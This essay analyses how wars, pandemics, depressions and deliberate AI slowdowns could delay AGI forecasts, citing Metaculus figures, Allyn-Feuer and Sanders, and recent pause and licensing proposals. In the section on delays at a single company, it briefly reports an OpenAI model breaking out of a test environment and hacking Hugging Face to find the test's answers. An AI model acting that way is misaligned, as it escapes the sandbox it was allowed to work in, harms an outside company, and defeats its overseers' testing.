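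The constant rate for AGI is also artificial. It gives AGI the same chance of arriving each month, provided it hasn't arrived yet, whereas most forecasters expect that chance to rise for a while. If AGI instead took exactly three years whenever nothing interrupted it, the interruption would come first 14% of the time rather than 18%.

### When progress resumes

Most wars and depressions would only delay AGI. To allow for this, suppose each interruption stops progress for a fixed number of years, after which progress resumes from the same point and at the same rate. Each year of progress again carries a 5% chance of interruption. The table gives the resulting medians in years from now.

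| Conditional median | Chance that an interruption comes first | Median with permanent stops | Median with five-year delays | Median with two-year delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 18% | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 27% | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 42% | 16.5 | 12.3 | 11.0 |
| 20 | 59% | None | 24.8 | 22.0 |

If the median forecast for AGI is three years away without interruptions, possible five-year delays move it to 3.3 years, and so do possible permanent stops. The effect is the same because a five-year delay that begins before the 3.3-year mark will still be under way at that point. The forecasts differ later on. Without interruptions, the chance of AGI reaches 90% after ten years. With five-year delays, it takes about 13 years to reach 90%, and with permanent stops it never does, because the chance levels off at 82%.

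When AGI is 20 years away, the length of the interruption matters much more. Five-year delays push the median back by almost five years, a modest correction for such a distant date, while permanent stops leave no median date at all. Converting a long-range forecast therefore depends mainly on how likely an interruption is to be permanent or to last for decades.

A reader who sets a limit on the delay can sometimes convert a forecast without estimating the chance of an interruption. Halstead's probability of an automated coder was 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. Suppose interruptions never speed AI up and never delay it by more than five years in total. Then any world that would have had an automated coder by January 2030 without interruptions will have one by January 2035, so the unconditional probability for January 2035 must lie between 60% and 80%. This method works for a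 counterfactual forecast, even if interruptions mostly happen in the worlds where AI advances fastest.

The delay from a halt can be much shorter than the halt itself. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in November 2026 that the company would put off its next model's pretraining, the main and most expensive stage of training, by six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, since the company's research continues in the meantime, though he thought the true delay was slightly longer.

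Other measures can delay AGI by more than their own length. Amodei also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly better model to improve later ones. Lifland assumed that this began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement. He estimated that it would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two months, and Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which could do nearly all white-collar work, by three and a half to five months. For a 14-day waiting period, he estimated delays of about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. The correction for the same policy therefore differs by milestone.

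### What a reader needs for a conversion

A full conversion requires four pieces of information:

- **The condition, including how long it has to hold.** Take the forecaster with a 20-year conditional median and a 5% yearly rate of interruptions. Among only those worlds in which AGI arrives before any interruption, the median is about eight years, because worlds with a long wait rarely avoid an interruption. Both numbers follow from the same beliefs, and both could be published as "assuming no catastrophe".
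- **The chance of an interruption by each date.** One number can't convert a whole curve. At 5% a year, the chance of at least one interruption is 14% within three years, 39% within ten and 63% within 20.
- **The delay that an interruption would cause,** for the particular milestone, and the chance that it would be permanent.
- **How the chance of an interruption depends on AI progress.** Without this, a reader can't tell whether to treat a counterfactual date as a conditional one.

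Published forecasts usually state the condition at most, and omit the other information needed for the conversion. Lifland and colleagues, for example, gave no probability of a slowdown with their November dates, so a reader who wants an unconditional date has to supply that probability. Lifland's later estimates cover the delay that a few specific policies would cause, but not the chance that anyone adopts them.

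Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give much more helpful figures. For war, they multiply the 40% chance that one breaks out by a 75% chance that it pushes their milestone past the deadline, which gives a 30% chance of derailment. Both numbers apply to a world that is otherwise on course for AGI, so they already include some dependence on AI progress. A reader using these figures would multiply a forecast that assumed no war by 0.7, which would turn 60% into 42%. They don't give a separate probability for each date, and spreading the 40% evenly over 20 years is a poor substitute if, as they believe, the risk of war rises as AGI gets closer.

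## How likely a war, pandemic or depression is to intervene

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders published the fullest estimate of how likely interruptions are to delay AGI in a 2023 essay contest entry. The contest's judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at roughly 10% to 45%, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argued that it was 0.4%. They listed ten things that must all go right, estimated the chance of each assuming the earlier ones had gone right, and multiplied the chances.

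Five of the ten steps are technical, such as inventing the algorithms and making them cheap to run. The other five require that interruptions don't "derail" AGI, meaning delay it past the deadline. The paper also gives rougher estimates for a deadline of 2100.

| Interruption | Chance of avoiding derailment, 2043 deadline | Chance of avoiding derailment, 2100 deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 70% | 90% |
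| Delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 95% |
| War | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemic | 90% | 95% |
| Severe depression | 95% | 98% |
| All five, multiplied | 38% | 72% |
| War, pandemic and depression only | 60% | 84% |

On these figures, there is a 40% chance that a war, pandemic or depression prevents AGI from arriving by 2043. Including regulation and disruption caused by AI itself raises the chance to 62%.

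Those odds are gloomy, but they explain little of why the forecast is as low as 0.4%. The five technical steps alone multiply to about 1.1%, so AGI would almost certainly miss the deadline even if no interruption were possible. One technical step, getting the cost of running AGI below $25 an hour, has a 16% chance and lowers the forecast more than all five interruptions combined.

When readers questioned them, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agreed that the technical steps assume nothing out of the ordinary happens in the world. Their forecast is therefore 1.1% if no catastrophe intervenes, and 0.4% without that assumption. A reader can reject the technical estimate and still use the odds of interruption, which is helpful because the technical estimate now looks too low. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before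 2028. That milestone doesn't need robots, but removing the robots from the 2023 forecast raises its technical figure only to 1.8%, even though its deadline is 15 years later than theirs.

### How they estimated the chance of war

Neither of them is an expert on war, so they collected other people's forecasts. One set came from six superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. In July 2021, their median estimate was a 14% chance that a conflict between China and Taiwan would kill at least 100 people within five years. If the yearly risk stays the same, the chance over 15 years is 36%.

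Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also used annual polls of international relations scholars. In three successive years, 6%, 11% and 7% of respondents predicted military conflict over Taiwan in the next year. They treated the average, about 8%, as a rough yearly probability, which gives 71% over 15 years. This seems like a mistake, because the poll result would be the same whether the other 92% of scholars each thought the chance of conflict was 1% or 30%.

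Other evidence pointed to a lower risk. China and Taiwan had kept an unofficial ceasefire for 44 years. Shares in TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, were trading at about 13 times yearly earnings, which suggests that investors did not expect an invasion soon.

Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a great-power war by 2043 at 45% and the chance of a third world war by 2050 at 23%. A group of about 30 superforecasters and specialists gave a 2% chance that nuclear war would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050.

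They leaned towards the low end of these estimates, at perhaps 30% for Taiwan and 10% for a global war. Then they raised the total to 40%, because they expected progress toward AGI to make war more likely. This adjustment is fairly small, although they describe it as substantial. Without it, the chance of at least one war would be 37% if the two were independent, or 30% if every global war began over Taiwan. So progress toward AGI adds between 3 and 10 percentage points, and the rest of the 40% comes from ordinary geopolitics.

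Multiplied by their 75% chance that a severe war would delay AGI past the deadline, this 40% gives the 30% chance of derailment.

### Whether the odds can be multiplied

Multiplying the probabilities of ten uncertain steps will produce a small number, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that this method is "almost fated to produce low odds". They discuss a famous failure from 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver split Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave each a 50% chance, and arrived at about 2%. But if Trump had already won the first five stages, he would surely have been the favourite in the sixth. Critics of the 0.4% estimate suspected it contained the same error.

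They replied that they had estimated each step for a world in which the earlier steps had succeeded, and that this changed many of the numbers. For example, they assumed much faster construction of chip factories than they otherwise would have. They also pointed out that the same ten steps give a 41% chance of AGI by 2100, so the method can produce high probabilities when there is enough time.

The dispute over interruptions was mostly about whether shocks cause one another. One critic wanted a single estimate for all of them, arguing that the First World War, the Great Depression and the Second World War were causally linked. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought the worst wars, pandemics and recessions of the past century looked fairly independent. They added that anyone making a single estimate would still have to start from the frequency of each kind of shock.

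The critic may be right about the history, but that makes little difference to the chance of avoiding all three outside shocks. War, pandemic and depression have separate chances of 30%, 10% and 5% of derailing AGI. If they never coincided, the chance of avoiding all three would be 55%. If pandemics and depressions derailed AGI only when a war did too, it would be 70%. Multiplying gives 60%, which is not far from either. With all five interruptions the range is wider, from 15% to 70%, so it matters more whether, for example, a war scare would also bring regulation.

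A more damaging objection is that the method assumes shocks can only lower the chance of AGI by 2043. A war might raise it if a frightened government spent heavily on AI research. When the pair asked one critic for the chance that an invasion of Taiwan would make AGI by 2043 *more* likely, he guessed 20%, or higher if the invasion came before about 2030. If he is right, the 30% for war is somewhat too high.

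Critics also complained that a war doesn't make AGI impossible, so avoiding one shouldn't be listed as a step AGI has to pass. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had a good answer, which is that their figures count only shocks that delay AGI past the deadline, and they expected most wars, pandemics and depressions not to. They gave severe wars high odds of causing such a delay because they expected AGI to arrive late in the period, if at all. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 could accept their 40% chance of war and still think 75% is far too high a chance that the war would delay AGI past 2043.

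### Taiwan since 2023

Most of the 40% came from the risk of war over Taiwan, and forecasts of an invasion at first appear to have fallen. The main forecast is Metaculus' *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens, 2022). In May 2023 forecasters gave a 29% chance of an invasion before 2030 and 40% before 2035. By early 2025 the figures were 25% and 34%.

But the passage of time explains this fall. A 29% chance spread evenly from May 2023 to the end of 2029 is about 5% a year. With five years left, the same yearly risk would give 23%, slightly less than the 25% that forecasters gave. In November 2025, the forecast on casens' question was 10% before 2028, again about 5% a year, so the yearly risk implied by the forecasts had hardly changed in two and a half years.

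News in 2026 suggests a lower near-term risk of war over Taiwan. Xi Jinping had ordered China's armed forces to be capable of taking the island by 2027, but then removed many of the commanders who would have had to lead the attack. ICDS (2026), an Estonian defence think tank, reported in March that only two men were left to run the commission that oversees 15 departments and five regional commands, and thought an attack unlikely in those circumstances. It also raised the possibility that Xi dismissed his top general for thinking an immediate attack infeasible, which would imply a higher risk. Improve the News' *Will There be a Military Crisis in the Taiwan Strait in 2026?* quotes the analyst Amanda Hsiao, who believed the purges had put off an invasion for at least two years.

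American officials hold a similar view, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (October 2026). They cite delays in China's military preparations and its hopes for Taiwan's 2028 election. China may consider force after that election if the party that favours independence wins again. The risk may therefore have moved to 2028 and later, when several current AGI forecasts have their medians. The officials don't necessarily disagree with Metaculus, since an event with a 5% chance is unlikely.

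A blockade could also cut off Taiwan's chips without an invasion. In November 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 40% chance of a full-scale blockade before 2030 and 70% before 2035, up from 35% and 45% in May 2023. Only 90 people had answered that question, compared with 886 for the invasion question, so its numbers are less trustworthy. But they are consistent with other evidence that China is more likely to use force short of invasion. Writing for a Swedish institute, von Sydow (2024) reviewed a decade of forecasts in *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?* A significant share of experts thought China would probably use some kind of force within ten years, though forecasters still rated the overall risk of war as low.

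How much a conflict would delay AGI depends partly on when it starts. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected an invasion of Taiwan to cut off AI chips for years, provided it came before people had built enough hardware for AGI. In 2023, any invasion in the following decade seemed certain to meet that condition. If AGI is only two or three years away, developers may already own much of the hardware they need, and chips in American data centres would keep working while Taiwan's factories stood idle.

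That reasoning fails if the war spreads. In October 2024, Metaculus' *If China invades Taiwan before 2035, will the US respond* (2022) gave a 65% chance of an American military response to an invasion. A war between the two leading AI countries could damage data centres and power grids as well as chip supply, or it could make both governments spend far more on AI.

### World war and nuclear weapons

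Forecasts of a world war have barely moved. On Metaculus, the forecast for *Will there be a "World War Three" before 2050?* was 23% in May 2023, 25% in June 2026 and 22% in September, with about 3,300 people taking part. Each figure implies a risk of roughly 1% a year. The question's page lists the approach of AGI among the factors that raise the risk, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders would expect, so it's a little surprising that the yearly risk hasn't risen as AGI has come closer. Perhaps forecasters had already allowed for AGI in 2023, or perhaps few of them often revisit a question about 2050.

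Forecasters think a war between particular great powers is less likely. In October 2025, the Metaculus forecast for *Will there be a US-Russia war before 2050?* (Stevens, 2021) was 10%, or about 0.4% a year.

Surveys can make the danger sound much greater. Improve the News' *Will There Be World War III?* cites a 2025 survey by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, in which 40% of respondents expected a world war within ten years. Like the Taiwan polls, this figure is the share of people who expect a war, not the probability of one. Read as a probability, it would be about 5% a year, five times the Metaculus rate.

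The distinction between a catastrophe happening and a catastrophe delaying AGI is especially important for nuclear weapons. In May 2023, Metaculus forecasters gave a 31% chance that someone would detonate a nuclear weapon, other than in a test, before 2035. A single battlefield explosion would count, but it might not slow a laboratory in California at all. For the war in Ukraine, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed a 2% chance that it would escalate to include NATO and a 25% chance that the escalation would then be severe enough to delay AGI, which gives a 0.5% chance of delay. For a nuclear war between great powers before 2043, they put the chance of war at 10% and the chance that it would delay AGI at 70%, which gives 7%.

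One set of short-range nuclear forecasts, collected in late 2022, ranged from 1.6% to 17%, mostly for the following two to twelve months. Those periods passed without a detonation. That isn't strong evidence against forecasts of 5% or even 15%, but it is a reason not to extrapolate a forecast made in a frightening month over several years.

### Pandemics and depressions

For natural pandemics, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders relied mainly on *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, a 2021 paper in the journal PNAS. They used its estimates to get a yearly chance of about 1% for a pandemic as bad as the influenza of 1918, allowing for extreme epidemics to become about three times as frequent in the coming decades. Over 20 years this comes to 18%. They put the chance that a natural pandemic delays AGI past the deadline at only 5%, so they must have thought that just over a quarter of such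 pandemics would cause that delay. Their reasons include vaccines, help from AI in developing them, and the chance that the pandemic comes too late to matter.

The same paper estimates about a 2% chance per year of a pandemic like COVID-19, which works out to 33% over 20 years. Its table mistakenly gives 66.8%, which is the chance of *not* having one. The error doesn't seem to have affected the paper's estimate, which concerns more severe pandemics. COVID-19 disrupted chip supply chains but didn't obviously slow AI progress, since OpenAI released ChatGPT while the disease was still officially a global emergency.

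Engineered pandemics have no such record, so the forecasters had to combine expert opinions. A 2008 survey of specialists in global catastrophes gave a 10% chance of an engineered pandemic killing over a billion people by 2100, or about 2% by 2042. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of one that causes extinction, or does comparable damage to humanity's future, at 3% within a century, or 0.6% over 20 years. The forecasters supposed that a pandemic bad enough to derail AGI was ten times as likely, which gives 6%. They settled on a 5% chance of a derailing delay from an engineered pandemic. The factor of ten is a guess, and the expert estimates may also include pandemics released by AGI itself, which couldn't delay its arrival.

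American applications for ordinary patents fell by more than 40% in the Great Depression and didn't regain their earlier peak until the 1960s. They counted this as the only such event in about 200 years, which suggests a 10% chance of one in 20 years. They assumed that half of such depressions would delay AGI past the deadline, for a 5% chance of derailment.

The 5% estimate rests on a doubtful assumption, that half of financial crises would seriously delay AGI. A critic noted that research papers, patent applications and the size of AI models showed no visible dip after recent financial crises, and thought that perhaps one crisis in ten would cause a serious delay, which would lower the estimate to 1%. Investors in a downturn might also protect AI spending above everything else if AI seemed close to doing most work.

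On the other hand, a very expensive project can suffer from a downturn that doesn't affect most research. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders suggest that the mild recession of 1969 set back interplanetary travel by decades, because Congress stopped paying for successors to the Apollo programme. Frontier AI depends on heavy spending far more than most inventions of the 1930s did. AI investment could therefore collapse without a depression, and the 5% doesn't include that possibility.

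### What death tolls can tell forecasters

Another approach is to count past disasters. Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, did this in a post called *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*. He combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour, and kept the events that killed at least 1% of the world's population in less than ten years. He found 11 since 1500, which works out to about a 2% chance each year. If that rate still applied, there would be a 6% chance of one in the next three years.

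The list of events in Steinhardt's earlier draft, *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, shows why this number needs care. Six of the 11 events were famines, all in the 20th century or earlier and nearly all in India or China. Two more were epidemics in 16th-century Mexico. Only the two world wars and the 1918 influenza look like events that would halt a global industry. All three fell between 1914 and 1945, and nothing since then has qualified as such an event.

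Eighty-one years without such an event might be luck, since a gap that long would happen about one time in five at a rate of 2% a year. Steinhardt thinks famines have probably declined for good, because people produce and store food better. He suspects wars declined because of American dominance, which may be ending. So the historical rate is probably too high for famine and may be about right for war and disease.

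His history also supports the critics who thought shocks cause one another. Famine weakened Europe before the Black Death, and most of those who died in the colonisation of the Americas died of disease. Smaller disasters are more common. Events that killed at least 0.1% of humanity occurred at a rate of about 8% a year, but many of them would barely affect chip factories today.

Steinhardt estimated a 0.2% chance per year of a disaster that kills at least 10% of humanity. None of his 11 events since 1500 was nearly that deadly, so he extrapolated from the pattern that catastrophes become about half as frequent when the death toll doubles.

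Hadshar reports on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts debated catastrophic risks in teams between June and October 2022. The median superforecaster gave a 0.85% chance that a catastrophe would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2030, and a 3.85% chance by 2050. That is between 0.1% and 0.15% a year, slightly below Steinhardt's rate. The figures for nuclear war were 0.5% by 2030 and 1.83% by 2050, and the figure for natural and engineered diseases together was 1.8% by 2100.

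This isn't fully independent of the estimate for 2043. Sanders took part in a forecasting tournament on existential risk that year, apparently the same one, and his team there made the 2% forecast of a devastating nuclear war.

These figures are compatible with a 40% chance that a war, pandemic or depression derails AGI, even though they are much lower. A catastrophe that killed 800 million people would almost certainly delay AGI, but a blockade of Taiwan could kill very few people and still deprive AI developers of years of chip supply. Forecasts of mass death therefore give only a very low minimum for the chance of an interruption.

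### From twenty years to three

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made their estimates for a period of almost 20 years, whereas many current forecasts put AGI about three years away. The simplest way to convert the estimates is to assume that derailing shocks strike at a constant rate, so the chance of getting through three years without one is the 20-year chance raised to the power 3/20. The chance that no war, pandemic or depression derails AGI development then rises from 60% to about 93%, leaving a 7–8% chance of derailment. For all five interruptions, the chance of avoiding derailment rises from 38% to about 86%, leaving about 14%. The estimate for regulation, one of the five, is a guess about politics made in early 2023, before most of the current debate about pausing AI.

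Their own estimates for 2100 show that a constant rate is only a rough guide. If derailment had a constant rate, the three outside shocks would have an 86% chance of keeping AGI from arriving by 2100. They put the chance at 16%. They surely expected more wars by 2100 than by 2043, but a war in 2040 would leave 60 years to recover before then.

But even a short delay matters when the deadline is near. Suppose that AGI is equally likely to arrive at any point before the deadline, and that a shock at the start of the period delays it by one year. AGI would then miss a deadline 20 years away in one case in 20, and a deadline three years away in one case in three. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders could reasonably ignore mild pandemics and ordinary recessions in a forecast for 2043, but a forecast for 2029 has to account for them, so in this respect the 7–8% is too low for 2029.

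A shock that cuts the supply of new chips takes time to slow research that runs on existing ones, so a shock a few months before the deadline may not affect whether AGI arrives by then. But if the risk of war rises as AGI approaches, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders believed, and AGI is now close, the yearly risk of war should already be above their 20-year average.

Current forecasts are a check on the rescaled figure. The table converts each one to a three-year chance, assuming a constant rate. The last column is a rough judgment of whether the event would delay AGI that was otherwise about three years away.

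| Event | Forecast or rate | Chance within three years | Would it delay AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion of Taiwan | 25% before 2030 (Metaculus, early 2025) | 16% | Probably, unless developers already have enough chips |
| Full-scale blockade of Taiwan | 40% before 2030 (Metaculus, November 2025) | 31% | Only if it lasts for many months |
| Third world war | 22% before 2050 (Metaculus, September 2026) | 3% | Very probably |
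| Nuclear detonation other than a test | 31% before 2035 (Metaculus, May 2023) | 9% | Probably not, if it stays a single attack |
| Pandemic as bad as 1918 | 1% a year (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders) | 3% | Perhaps, by months or a few years |
| Pandemic like COVID-19 | 2% a year (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders) | 6% | Probably by little |
| Severe depression | 0.5% a year (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders) | 1.5% | Perhaps, if AI investment falls too |
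| Catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity | 0.85% by 2030 (Hadshar) | 0.3% | Almost certainly |

The rows overlap, so they can't simply be added. An invasion of Taiwan accounts for most of the risk. The 16% estimate for an invasion is probably too high now, given what officials and analysts have concluded about 2027. If the risk is 2% in 2027 and matches the Metaculus rate in each of the two years after that, the three-year chance is about 13%. If half of such invasions would delay AGI appreciably, they add 6 or 7 percentage points to the chance of a delay. Pandemics, depressions and other wars might add 3 or 4 more. The total is about 10%, slightly above the rescaled estimate from 2023.

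The blockade could roughly double this total. If the 90 forecasters are right to give it a 31% chance within three years, and even a third of blockades would last long enough to delay AGI, it would add as much as 10 percentage points. The chance that an outside shock delays AGI in the next few years therefore depends more on whether those forecasters are right, and on how many chips AI developers already have if a blockade begins, than on pandemics, depressions or nuclear war.

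## How likely a deliberate slowdown is

If AGI arrives sooner, there is less time for a war or pandemic to intervene, but the chance of a deliberate slowdown may be hardly any lower. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated a 30% chance that regulation would derail AGI within about 20 years. If that risk builds up evenly, it is only 5% over three years, but it stays at 30% if governments react to some capability that AI must reach on its way to AGI.

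Unlike a pandemic, a slowdown also has influential supporters. Fist and Khan, in *Should we pace AI self improvement*, report that more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed a letter asking the government to help build the tools for a slowdown. On the day the letter came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an interviewer that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Pacing means controlling how quickly AI reaches new levels of capability.

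For a forecast that puts AGI about three years away, a slowdown may well be the most likely interruption. But almost all the slowdowns that companies and governments tried in 2026 were too small to change an AGI date noticeably.

### How far each kind of slowdown could move the date

Most AGI forecasts are about when AGI will first arrive anywhere in the world. If the leading developer stops, its closest rival carries on, so the pause delays AGI by no more than the gap between them. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and that their lead over Chinese models is 6 to 12 months or less. One company acting alone could therefore delay AGI by a few months at most.

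The United States could do more by slowing all of its companies at once. In *How to pace the US frontier*, published shortly after the employees' letter, the AI Futures Project estimates that the American lead is about four to eight months. But the group thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped, because much of China's progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using American algorithms. It concludes that the United States can gain at most a year or so of extra time on its own, while an international agreement could provide years and potentially decades.

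The one-year limit assumes that the United States would speed up again rather than let China overtake it. If the United States stayed paused anyway, the first AGI would probably be Chinese, and it could arrive well over a year late because China would have lost the American research it now relies on.

A single company therefore could not achieve a slowdown of a year or more, and the United States acting alone could only barely do so.

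### Delays at a single company

Amodei wrote that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining was not a response to any safety or security incident, and called it "very substantial" in such a close race. The delay could be substantial in that sense and still postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, as Lifland estimates, because the researchers can spend the six weeks finding better methods to use in the run when it begins in January.

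But Lifland's figure of two or three days covers only the postponed run. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to work such as alignment. That could easily slow capability progress more than the late start, because those employees stop improving the models for as long as the move lasts. Anthropic's experimental 14-day waiting period would also cause a longer delay than the late start if the company kept using it.

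OpenAI's partial halt had a different cause. In July, one of its models broke out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to look for the test's answers. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that Altman said on a podcast that OpenAI had at least partly halted to fix its alignment problems. Such a halt stops research as well as a training run, so each week of it should slow progress more than a week of Anthropic's delay. But it would still have to last months to change the date of the first AGI by more than a rival's lead.

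### Delays to release

A government can keep a finished model from the public without slowing the research behind it. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. That month's executive order also called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, which Lawfare published in October, calls the result licensing in practice.

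The June order kept customers from using two models for 19 days. It left the research behind them intact, and any effect on later research would have been indirect, through lost revenue or lost user feedback.

It could even have helped research a little, because a company that can't serve customers has spare chips. The AI Futures Project proposes slowing progress by doing the opposite, making companies spend most of their computing power on customers so that less is left for research. No slowdown showed up afterwards, and by November METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate.

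Anthropic has since held back the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Its pretraining delay, by contrast, left all its current models available and postponed one that does not yet exist, as Rojas notes.

Whether a release delay changes a forecast depends on the milestone. A superhuman AI researcher could start work inside a company months before anyone outside may use it, so a release rule does not change when that milestone is reached. But a long government review could postpone the public announcement that the Metaculus question requires.

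A licensing rule could also cover a company's internal training and internal use of AI. In a proposal that Lifland quotes and supports, Amodei wants the government to be able to block these, as well as commercial releases, if they pose an unacceptable risk to the public. A regulator that used this power often could slow capabilities a great deal.

### A national cap on training

The United States did not cap AI training in 2026. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. In November, the magazine Reason criticised the bill for criminalising AI that already exists, and reported that Casar's priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. The bill has not become law and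 has had no visible effect on AI progress. If it passed and the government enforced it, it would cause a far larger slowdown than anything a company has done.

The AI Futures Project proposes caps of varying strictness. The simplest would require companies to spend all their computing power on serving customers, which amounts to a pause. A milder version would reserve 70% for customers and 25% for safety research that companies must publish, leaving 5% for making AI more capable. Another would make companies wait, perhaps nine months, after an AI finishes training before using it in their research.

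If the delays Lifland estimates for a waiting period of 60 to 90 days grow in proportion to the wait, the nine-month rule would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about seven months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 15 months. These figures are rough because they extrapolate far beyond 90 days, but they suggest that a strict national rule could delay AGI by a year without stopping all training. The AI Futures Project expects such a rule to have its largest effects in worlds where AI would otherwise take off fastest.

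People disagree about how quickly the government could impose a cap. The group thinks the government could require pacing today with essentially no further preparation. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post objected that no existing law mentions training runs or capability limits, and estimated that a new law would take four to six years to produce an enforceable rule. Another replied that the executive branch had already been giving AI companies orders that year without a new law, and that Congress has passed emergency bills within days, as it did after the 11 September 2001 attacks.

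The June order supports the second reader's point about speed. It is weaker evidence that a president could keep a whole industry from training large models for a year, because companies would have far more reason to sue and far more time to win in court.

### An international halt

No government agreed in 2026 to halt AI development, though there were proposals and some preparation. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* website calls this "Plan A", which is "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction".

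The plan described in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* would delay AGI, as defined here, less than it would delay superintelligence. It lets AI reach the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s and pauses it there. If AI would otherwise have reached that level by 2030, the plan delays AGI by about five years, half as long as it delays superintelligence.

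Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, propose a stricter slowdown. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict large training runs and dangerous research until development can proceed safely, but people would keep access to current AI. The halt would have no fixed length, so it could remove most of the probability that a forecast gives to AGI arriving in the next decade.

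The employees' letter, published in late July, was a much smaller request. Its signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz stresses that this is a request to prepare for a slowdown, not to start one. The letter initially had 1,224 signatures, including Amodei's, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. By one count, the signers included almost 10% of Anthropic's staff but only about 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. The letter did not slow anything by itself, but it could shorten the time between a decision to halt and a working agreement.

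A halt that collapses may delay AGI by less time than the halt lasted. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that companies would keep accumulating chips during a deal, and might have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power when it broke down. They would then make up some of the lost time. Plan A is meant to prevent this catch-up by having the new data centres destroyed if the deal fails.

The date of the agreement matters too. If Lifland and colleagues are right that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, an agreement in 2029 would come too late to delay it, but could still delay AGI or superintelligence by years.

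### What forecasters have predicted

Published probabilities are scarce, and most concern events much smaller than a year's delay. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all* (2024) asked about a pause before 2026. A play-money market, *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, copied the question and gave a much higher probability. For a deal on the scale of Plan A, the main numbers are the proposal authors' estimates, reported by 80,000 Hours.

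| Forecast | Terms | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, mid-2025, 85 forecasters | One of three named companies announces before 2026 that it is pausing all training runs above a certain size, citing safety | 2.5% |
| Play-money copy of that question | The same; "The length of the pause does not matter" | 12% |
| Metaculus, mid-2025 | At least three frontier labs issue a joint statement before 2026, committing to constrain their AI's capabilities | 10% |
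| Writers of *AI 2040*, July 2026 (80,000 Hours) | Plan A "or something like it" happens | 5–20% |

In November, Anthropic put off what was presumably its largest training run and gave safety as the reason. A lenient judge might have counted this as a pause under the first question if it had come a year earlier. Forecasters had given such an announcement a 2.5% chance, but Anthropic's delay set dangerous capabilities back by only a few days. The forecast was therefore not evidence of whether AGI would be delayed, or for how long.

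The *AI 2040* estimate is much closer to what a reader needs, but it has no deadline, and "something like it" is vague. Its authors badly want the plan to succeed, but that doesn't seem to have made them very optimistic, since they consider it unlikely even at the top of their range. Kokotajlo became more hopeful after the employees' letter and raised his probabilities for the more cautious futures, though he warned that all his numbers are guesses.

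None of these forecasts gives the chance of a slowdown that delays AGI by at least a year. No recent expert survey seems to have asked for it either. A forecasting platform could easily pose a question with a verifiable answer, such as whether any law or treaty will limit training runs in both the United States and China for at least 12 months before 2030.

### Competition against alarm

The first reason not to expect a halt is competition, and even people who want a slowdown cite it. The signers of the employees' letter wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. The *AI 2040* team does not expect whoever leads the race to slow down alone. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

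Financial incentives add to the pressure to keep racing. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he doubts that the industry should regulate itself. He doesn't think the race is inevitable, since regulation can change what companies find profitable. But Axios describes a gridlocked Congress and an administration that had only just accepted the idea of AI safety.

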